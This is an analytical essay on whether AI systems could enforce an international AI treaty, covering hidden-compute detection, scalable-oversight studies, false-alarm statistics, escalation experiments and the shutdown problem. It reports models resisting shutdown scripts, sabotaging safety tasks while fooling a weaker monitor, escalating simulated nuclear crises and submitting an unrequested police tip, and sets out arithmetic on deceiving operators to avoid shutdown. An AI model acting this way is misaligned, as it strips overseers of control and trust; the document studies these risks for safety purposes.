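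The enforcers should also give their reasons before anyone counts the votes, because how to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. If one has misread a power meter, someone can check the meter. If they agree on the facts but read the treaty differently, the question should go to the parties or their legal panel. Otherwise, two AI systems could outvote a third on what the parties promised each other.

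## Must the enforcer be more capable than the states and systems it polices?

Several enforcers voting together are no use if a violator can outwit all of them. A state planning to break a treaty would presumably ask its best AI system for help, and whether the enforcer must be more capable than that system depends on the task. Detecting a breach often takes access and good sensors more than intelligence, much as a sniffer dog can find explosives without knowing how to make them. Judging is harder because the judge has to follow arguments that the accused state's AI may have written. Coercion requires a way to make a powerful state stop, which may have little to do with intelligence.

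### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA has no army and builds no bombs, yet it inspects states far stronger than itself. Much of its work resembles auditing. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors take measurements to check whether it is all still there. They can do this well without knowing how to design a warhead.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency's method covered only what states chose to declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade, mostly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre the agency already knew about. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Jacques Baute, who then headed the agency's Iraq office, blames a general assumption that states which had renounced the bomb would keep their word. Mayhew (2023) records that one of the agency's first proposals afterwards was to reaffirm its right to carry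 out special inspections, a power it already had.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to see any person, document or place. The IAEA began with a team of three professionals. Its inspectors arrived without warning and wiped surfaces with cloths, which laboratories checked for particles left by nuclear work. Other governments lent specialists, and the agency used photographs from U-2 spy planes. By Baute's account, the agency had broadly uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme well before Iraq's revised declaration in 1995. The agency couldn't have built a bomb itself, but it had the right to inspect and the help of states that could recognise a bomb programme.

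In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. American intelligence agencies, with far more money and staff, had believed there was one, but the American-led search after the invasion did not contradict the IAEA's finding. Baute was assessing his own office, but the outcome supports him, because inspectors on the ground had learned more than the agencies watching from outside.

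Iraq was an unusually favourable case, though, because it had just lost a war and was under sanctions. Even so, it secretly destroyed equipment and documents in 1991. It handed over many of its papers on enrichment and weapon design only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country. A superpower is unlikely to accept anything like Resolution 687.

### How much computing could a state hide?

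Physical limits also help a weak inspector, because a cheat's chips need electricity and give off heat however clever its AI is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by their distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

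Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A hidden cluster of N chips would therefore reach a limit of C operations in C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Hidden H100s | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
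|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Something like a shipping container | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Distinctive cooling plant, unless disguised | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to disguise | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The higher a treaty sets its limit on training compute, the less capable the enforcer has to be at finding hidden projects. A project small enough to hide easily would take decades to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a container of chips behind a warehouse could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s, and someone would have to find any that were hidden.

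Deliberate concealment makes the enforcer's job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the top of that range would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a 100,000-chip cluster could work on the seabed under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect its construction, and maintenance trips might later reveal it. A cluster in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain.

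Better training methods also shrink the projects an enforcer has to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, few enough to fit in a building shared with an ordinary business.

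A more capable enforcer could be better at piecing together weak evidence of a violation, such as an unusual electricity contract and three engineers who have stopped publishing. But it could not recover details that a photograph didn't capture. For finding hidden chips, the right to enter the building would probably help more than greater capability.

### When the accused is cleverer than the judge

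Shulman's idea of letting a weaker system cross-examine a stronger one relies on answers being easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. If evidence of a breach is similarly easy to check, a modest model can verify it. But there is rarely such a short proof of innocence, and a strong system could explain suspicious records with a false account that a weaker judge can't fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, although they were also better critics.

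One remedy is to have a second strong system argue the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over unfamiliar scientific and technical questions, each with two possible answers. The share of human judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When judges heard from only one advocate, they did no better than before. A treaty judge should never hear only from the accused state's AI, but 57.6% accuracy would still be far too low to justify punishing anyone.

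Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both still finished far ahead of the people, but the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief, so the comparison is uneven. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that weaker judges did better in 10 of 12 comparisons when the stronger models tried to resolve their disagreement instead of debating, but an accused state's system would have little reason to cooperate.

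Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it. They used the results to give each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role, and compared those ratings with the model's general ability. They then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would expect to score about 91%.

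| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate score is by far the highest, but a judge would get 50% by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume that the Guard has help from a chain of models, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The chain has whatever number of steps works best. Success generally falls further as the capability gap widens.

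These figures are more a warning than a forecast for treaties. The models are now old and were instructed to play a role. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis succeeded only about 50% of the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the models tested. The Guards also had little evidence besides text, whereas a treaty enforcer could count chips and rerun jobs.

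Under the deterrence condition, even a 10% chance of catching a cheat would be enough if the penalty were more than ten times the gain and others could still impose it afterwards. Engels and colleagues point out that the risk of failure grows with repeated attempts, since an enforcer that stops 95% of them has less than an even chance of stopping 14 in a row.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

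*AI 2027* imagines how a weaker overseer might detect sabotage and still fail. In the story, Agent-3 monitors the stronger Agent-4, which knows how to look good to it. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to spoil them. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders know that a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so they hesitate to act.

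A stronger system might also find loopholes that no drafter imagined, or act before the enforcer could respond. Speed matters less for a training run that takes weeks than for a cyberattack on the enforcer itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that one of today's most serious state hacking operations might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people, while a future one might use 100,000 AI systems as good as human experts. A superintelligent system might invent a way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. Designing safeguards now against an opponent like that is probably futile, according to the paper. A weak enforcer therefore has its best chance if the treaty takes effect before anyone has such a system.

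### Exempting the enforcer from its own treaty

If only the strongest AI could judge compliance, a treaty that limits AI would have to exempt its enforcer. Anyone who stole that system, or a host government that seized the building housing it, would then have an AI the treaty forbids. In *AI 2027*, stealing even the early model Agent-1 would speed up China's AI research by nearly 50%.

The exemption would also tend to grow. Whenever a state seemed to be making secret progress, the enforcer would need an upgrade to keep up, and the engineers building the upgrade would be doing the research that the treaty bans.

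The enforcer may need less of an exemption than this suggests. As long as everyone complies, no rival system exceeds the limit, so an enforcer trained up to the limit can match any of them. It needs extra capability only to cover the lead a cheat could build before being caught, and that lead is smaller if inspectors find hidden chips sooner. By the earlier formula, 1,000 hidden H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in six months, or six times MIRI's limit, and 10,000 could do about 60 times the limit.

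The parties could also avoid the exemption by using narrow systems. A program that can only find data centres in satellite images would not help a thief build weapons or better AI, but the thief could test disguises on it until one worked. Narrow systems are also poorly suited to weighing a state's defence against an accusation, so they could detect violations but do little of the judging.

Another option is to **run a legal model on more computing power**. A limit on training does not restrict how many copies of a finished model may run, or for how long. An enforcer with 100,000 declared chips would have 100 times the computing power of a cheat with 1,000 hidden ones. Someone who stole the enforcer's weights would get a model that the treaty already allowed, but none of the chips.

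It is less clear that extra computing can make up for lower ability. Carro and colleagues found that using panels of several AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, even as they added more judges. The enforcer would probably do better to use its computing power to rerun jobs and search records than to add judges.

Finally, the treaty could put **physical limits on everyone else**. If every advanced chip were in a monitored building, inspectors could stop a suspicious job by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, and it requires no intelligence. But they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and a power switch in China is useful only if China lets someone else use it. Inspectors also could not cut the power to chips hidden from them.

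For a treaty signed soon, combining physical limits with a model the treaty allows, run on plenty of chips, looks better than an exemption. If the parties did exempt a stronger system, they could at least keep it in one place with a very slow connection to the outside. Copying five terabytes of weights would take about 11 hours at a billion bits a second, but more than 1,000 years at 1,000 bits a second, which is fast enough to send short verdicts. The slow connection would stop hackers from copying the weights over the network, but it wouldn't stop soldiers from carrying off the machines.

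### Where would the force come from?

An enforcer with its own forces would need the most capability. To coerce a superpower, it would need weapons that could survive a first strike, factories to replace them and an electricity supply that no party could cut. Even an enforcer stronger than a nuclear-armed state would hesitate to attack it. Anyone who captured the enforcer would also capture its arsenal, and it would be unclear whether a system able to defeat every signatory was policing them or ruling them.

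**Control of supplies** requires much less strength. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. An embargo would take effect slowly because the state would keep the chips it already had. If a state had a fifth of the world's chips and the world's stock doubled during the embargo, its share would fall to a tenth. The suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo would threaten China much more than America. The enforcer would also depend on those governments to carry out the embargo.

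The enforcer could instead have **a presence inside the parties' own systems**. The gradual replacement in *AI 2027* is an extreme version, in which a defector would have to fight part of its own infrastructure. A milder version would use chips that stop working unless their licences are renewed. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, half of a country's licensed chips would stop within 15 days of the enforcer's decision to end renewals, and the rest within 30. The enforcer would not have to defeat anyone by force, but it would have to stay ahead of engineers who had the chips in their own laboratories and years to try to break the licensing lock. Older chips without the lock would keep running.

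That leaves **authority to call on states**, which the IAEA had in Iraq. The inspectors needed no weapons because the Security Council and the armies that had just won the war backed them. An enforcer with this authority could have modest capabilities, since other governments would supply the force. But it would be weakest against superpowers, the states that matter most, because few governments would attack or even sanction one on an AI's advice.

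Expiring licences would reduce that problem, because a penalty would take effect unless someone acted to stop it. Other governments would not have to agree on an attack, and the accused state would have to regain its licences. But a government would be unlikely to accept such licences on its own chips unless it was confident that the enforcer would not withhold them by mistake.

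## What happens when the enforcer accuses the wrong state?

A government whose chips stop working because an enforcer withholds their licences will want to know how often the enforcer's accusations are false. The answer depends on how rare violations are as well as on how accurate the enforcer is. If nearly every state complies, even a very accurate enforcer will make mostly false accusations.

### Why most alarms would be false

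Suppose a treaty covers 2,000 data centres, and exactly one of them is breaking the rules. The enforcer flags 99% of violators and only 1% of compliant sites. It will almost certainly flag the guilty site, but it will also flag about 20 of the 1,999 innocent ones. The chance that a given alarm is true is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 19.99) ≈ 4.7%.

A minister who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could conclude that a flagged site is 99% likely to be violating the agreement, when it is more than 95% likely to be compliant. If the enforcer scanned every month and made new errors each time, it would raise about 240 false alarms a year. But a clean result is reassuring, since the chance that an unflagged site is violating the agreement is only about 1 in 200,000.

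Testing the flagged sites a second time makes accusations much more reliable if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both tests have the same error rates, the guilty site has a 98% chance of failing both, and on average only 0.2 innocent sites fail both. A site that fails both tests is then about 83% likely to be guilty.

But suppose half of the false alarms come from something odd about the site, such as an unusual cooling system that both tests misread. About ten innocent sites then fail both tests, and only about 9% of the remaining alarms are true. If the second test makes all the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 4.7%. Running the same model again on the same file comes close to this, and even a rival's enforcer may share many of the model's errors. Sending someone to the site with a meter is a much better second test.

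In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search found only the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan looked for internet access, not wrongdoing, so the other flags weren't false accusations. But an enforcer searching a superpower's records would have just as much need for a second stage to review what the first one flagged.

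### Equal error rates, unequal accusations

The same arithmetic makes it hard to treat two states equally. Suppose States A and B have 1,000 sites each, and the enforcer has the same error rates for both. Ten of A's sites are violating the treaty, but only one of B's is.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| False alarms | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | 91% |

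This enforcer would pass a neutrality test that compares error rates. But B, the more law-abiding state, could truthfully complain that nine out of ten accusations against it were wrong, compared with half of those against A.

The parties can't fix this just by adjusting the enforcer. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the same conflict affects the scores some American courts use to predict reoffending. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't have the same error rates for both groups and also be equally reliable when it predicts that someone will reoffend. The enforcer could demand stronger evidence before flagging B's sites, but then it would miss more of B's violations, and A would call that favouritism.

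It seems better to keep the error rates equal and require more evidence before punishing anyone. After a second independent test, about 1% of the alarms against A would be false and 9% of those against B. B would still be worse off, but by much less. In practice, nobody would know the true violation rates, and each state would deny committing any violations.

### Three alarms from the nuclear age

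Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, so he had to wait some minutes for them to confirm that nothing was coming. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

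Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning without him, so saying that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But given the arithmetic, he was right to ask whether the report fitted what a real attack would look like, and he had a second kind of sensor to check it against.

The second case took weeks to correct. On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had also seen activity at the site, and the two findings seemed to support each other. Officials suspected a secret nuclear test, and Washington asked Moscow to explain. Seismologists using data from more stations then placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. Their recordings also showed an aftershock, and the tremor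 itself looked like an earthquake. In early November, about 11 weeks after the tremor, the CIA said the event had not been a nuclear test.

The third case is still unresolved. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce this pattern, and Vela satellites had already detected 41 that other evidence confirmed. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, which had both joined the 1963 treaty banning such tests. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear and might have been sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid that had hit the satellite. Other American government scientists disagreed, and many later analysts think it was an Israeli test.

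The satellite was past its intended life, and its two light sensors had recorded the flash differently. Aircraft searching for radioactive debris found none, and later claims about traces in Australian sheep remain disputed. No state has admitted to a test. More careful analysis of the original signal could not replace this missing evidence, so a more capable enforcer would have had the same problem. To report the result honestly, it would have needed "unknown" as a possible verdict, in addition to "compliant" and "in breach".

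### Michigan's fraud detector

Governments have already used computers to accuse people, sometimes with terrible results. From October 2013 to August 2015, the American state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% of those accusations were wrong.

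A later review found a lower error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported on a batch of about 28,000 cases. The agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. Staff reportedly had some part in this second group of decisions, which may explain the lower rate.

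Missing data was another problem, besides the rarity of fraud. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records showing that a data-import fault often left MiDAS without the information it needed. MiDAS accused people anyway, and it ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. An AI enforcer could do well in every test before the treaty took effect and then fail in the same way if one country's records arrived incomplete.

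Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, the agency's finding of fraud survived only 8% of the time. The overall error rate was probably lower than this suggests, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

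### Do current models admit that they don't know?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions on a wide range of topics. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

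These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model with a 59% rate that answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly would get about 24 wrong and decline to answer 16. The rates show that a well-informed model isn't necessarily cautious, since GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. An enforcer would have a file to read, so its guessing rate might be quite different. Still, the range from 4% to 59% suggests that the parties could get an enforcer that guesses much less often if they tested for this before choosing a model.

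A model may also make an accusation that nobody asked for. In July 2026, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly three months later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The tip did little harm because it was ignored, but governments could not simply ignore a report from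 a treaty's official enforcer.

### How hard would it hit back?

An enforcer that chose its own penalties could turn a mistaken accusation into a crisis. Experiments in which models manage simulated crises give some reason to worry about this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The opponent saw only the aggressive act, much as a state penalized by mistake would see only the penalty. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

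No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options involved one. Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2's median peak on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but an enforcer watching a state approach a decisive advantage would always face a deadline.

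*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, running every prompt five times. On prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and may need different advice. If an AI enforcer showed a similar pattern, though, the penalty for a breach could depend on which state committed it.

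Consistency is not enough to make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. In a small, more encouraging follow-up, the models could reject the options on offer. In 14 of 24 answers about arms control, they rejected them and proposed conditional cooperation instead.

Earlier models behaved in similar ways. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five models ran simulated countries for 14 days, and all were prone to sudden escalation. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. None of these experiments involved policing a treaty, and the models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Still, the results are a good argument for writing the permitted penalties into the treaty instead of letting the enforcer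 devise its own.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure the parties need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let q be the chance that an alarm is true, H the harm that a response prevents if the state is guilty, and C the harm that it causes if the state is innocent. The response is worthwhile when

q × H > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (C + H).

Suppose that stopping a real violation is worth 100, and that each response in the table would stop it.

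| Response | Harm if the state is innocent | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 1% |
| Pause in the suspected work | 50 | 33% |
| Military strike | 1,000 | 91% |

With these invented numbers, a single alarm from the 2,000 data centres is 4.7% likely to be true, which justifies only an inspection. An alarm that passes two independent tests is 83% likely to be true, which justifies a pause but not a strike. This is the case for a graduated response. Its main drawback is that the first stage warns a guilty state, which may then hide the evidence or speed up its work.

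**Human confirmation** can stop a penalty that rests on an obvious mistake. But reviewers who see about 20 false alarms for every true one may start dismissing alarms out of habit. If they wrongly dismissed one true alarm in ten, detection after two tests would fall from 98% to 88%. Reviewers also need evidence of their own, as Petrov had from the radars, because an official who sees only the enforcer's summary adds very little information.

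The parties would need to build this requirement into the equipment. Fujimoto and Benz cite research in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Expiring chip licences pose a related problem, since a mistaken penalty would take effect without anyone's approval. The parties could require the enforcer to keep renewing licences until people had reviewed the case, up to a fixed deadline.

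Appeals work only if the accused knows what the evidence is and has time to answer it, as the Michigan case showed. But a cheating state can learn from the disclosed evidence how the enforcer found it. The parties could let an independent panel see all the evidence and give the accused only enough to respond to, though a state facing a severe penalty would probably demand to see the rest.

**Compensation** would make mistakes less harmful to innocent states and give the parties a reason to improve the enforcer. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a 30-day pause at a data centre with 10,000 chips costs $14.4 million. Pausing all 20 innocent sites after one scan would cost $288 million, more than half of the IAEA's annual regular budget. Inspecting the sites first would cost far less. Compensation also arrives late. Michigan did not agree to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly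 accused until 2022, seven years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases on its own.

### How long can the parties wait?

Breakout time limits how long all these safeguards can take. If a state needs 180 days to gain a decisive advantage, the enforcer takes 60 days to notice, and cutting off the chips takes another 30, then 90 days remain for inspections, human review and an appeal. An inquiry as slow as the one into the Kara Sea tremor, which took about 80 days, would just fit. If breakout took 120 days, only 30 days would remain, and the same inquiry would finish 50 days too late.

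A pause can solve this. If inspectors can confirm that the suspected work has stopped, the review can take as long as it needs without giving a guilty state time to advance that work. The parties should therefore pause the work before the review if breakout is fast, and otherwise review the accusation before any pause. Irreversible penalties should wait for the appeal in either case, unless the accused refuses to pause.

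This works best at a known data centre. Inspectors can't pause a project they haven't found, and a state in a military crisis may not dare to pause anything. The parties could also allow more time for checking by setting the treaty's limits low enough that a state that cheats starts far from a decisive advantage. Even with an excellent enforcer, a treaty is bad if it would leave people only minutes to check an alarm, as Petrov had.

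### Provoking false alarms and hiding behind them

Once states know how the enforcer responds to an alarm, they can exploit that response. A state could plant forged records to make its rival look guilty and trigger a 30-day pause in the rival's most important project. Making accusers pay for inspections that find nothing would discourage this, but it would also discourage poorer states from reporting honest suspicions.

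A state could also provoke alarms against itself. Suppose it runs one illegal data centre and 49 harmless ones that give off the same suspicious signals. Inspectors who visit five a month in random order have only a 60% chance of finding the illegal one within six months. The false alarms also wear down the inspectors' patience, and other governments may press the enforcer to leave an apparently innocent state alone. Something similar happened in Payne's simulation. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took, and Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat before GPT-5.2 attacked.

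A guilty state's simplest trick is to call a true alarm false. It could correctly cite the enforcer's own statistics, which show that more than 95% of first alarms are mistakes, or blame a faulty sensor or a model error. Some of Payne's models generated reasoning that an earlier accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation. If the Vela flash was a nuclear test, whoever carried it out has benefited from this sort of doubt for more than 45 years.

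Quick access to the site is probably the best answer to all of these tricks. An innocent state can use an inspection to clear itself, so the treaty could withhold compensation from any state that refuses one and treat the refusal as grounds for a pause. Refusal should not count as proof of guilt, because the state may have real military secrets in the building. Decoys call for more inspectors, paid for by the state whose sites keep setting off alarms. Making the enforcer less sensitive to that state's sites would give the state what it wanted from the decoys.

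## Can people correct the enforcer without making enforcement optional?

Reviews, appeals and pauses are useful only if someone can stop the enforcer. Otherwise, a misaligned enforcer could keep punishing innocent states, or do something worse, with the treaty's full authority. But the power to stop it is hard to assign safely, because an enforcer that any accused state could stop would not deter violations.

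The deterrence condition shows how much blocking a treaty can tolerate. Let p now be the chance that a cheat is caught and punished if nobody interferes, and let v be the chance that it manages to block the punishment. The treaty deters a breach only when

p × (1 − v) × L > G.

If p is 0.5, the penalty L is 50 and the gain G is 10, then 25 × (1 − v) must exceed 10, so v must stay below 0.6. But v differs from state to state. For a state with its own off switch, v is 1, so its expected penalty is zero. A close ally of that state might have a v of 0.9 and face an expected penalty of only 2.5, while a state with no powerful allies faces the full 25.

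### Why a system might protect its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how a powerful AI system would have to behave for people to be able to correct it. Such a "corrigible" system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any systems it builds must be corrigible too.

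An AI system can usually do more towards almost any goal if it stays on. An enforcer trained to minimise treaty violations might predict more violations after its shutdown, which would give it a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to equal what the system expects to earn by carrying on. Suppose an enforcer expects to score 100 points if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. It could give up 5 points to mislead them and cut that chance to 10%. If shutting down earns 60 points, the enforcer averages 80 by being honest and 91 by deceiving them. If shutting down earns 150, it would do better to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If shutting down earns 100, it gains nothing from deceiving its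 operators or provoking them.

Even a system that is perfectly indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because a capable system could look for ways to influence people that the definition of "deception" didn't cover. They found no design that met all their requirements.

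The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) examines critically in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It shows that, under six assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the system cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to the theorem reject this assumption. He also argues that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it doesn't follow that it will resist shutdown just because staying on would serve one of them.

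That seems right, and it suggests training an enforcer to treat tampering with its own controls as wrong in itself. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but developers would still have to show that the training worked.

### When the person at the switch is the accused

A more hopeful line of research gives the system an incentive to leave its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot designed to do what a human wants but uncertain about what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Because the human knows more about what they want, the robot can learn from their decision to switch it off.

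Suppose an enforcer is deciding whether to cut off a state's chip licences. Doing so has a 70% chance of benefiting the people the enforcer serves by 10 units and a 30% chance of harming them by 20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and the enforcer switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a well-informed person, who would allow the action if it were beneficial and stop it if it were harmful, is worth 7 on average.

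*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. If the person in the example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once unless e exceeds about 46%. But if the enforcer were certain that the penalty was right, waiting could only make things worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

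In both versions the robot serves one human. A treaty enforcer serves several governments, and the one trying to switch it off may be the one it has just accused. Suppose an accusation is equally likely to be true or false, and the accused state would always press the switch if innocent and 90% of the time if guilty. A press then raises the chance that the state is innocent only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the state's main rival, which would gain from the penalty, presses the switch instead. If the rival would do so for 60% of false accusations and 5% of true ones, its press raises the chance of innocence from 50% to 92%.

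The enforcer should give much more weight to an objection from a state that stands to lose by making it. Such an objection is evidence, but not proof, since rivals can trade favours.

Opposed interests also make it unclear whose wishes the enforcer should follow. Both states may want an enforcer that ignores a cheat's objections when they sign, but the one that later cheats will change its mind. The sensible answer is for the enforcer to follow the rules both states agreed to, including those about who may stop it. But a misaligned enforcer could exploit those rules. For example, if a shutdown required both states' approval, the enforcer could prevent it by keeping just one of them satisfied.

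### Do current models accept shutdown?

Thorstad reviews a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

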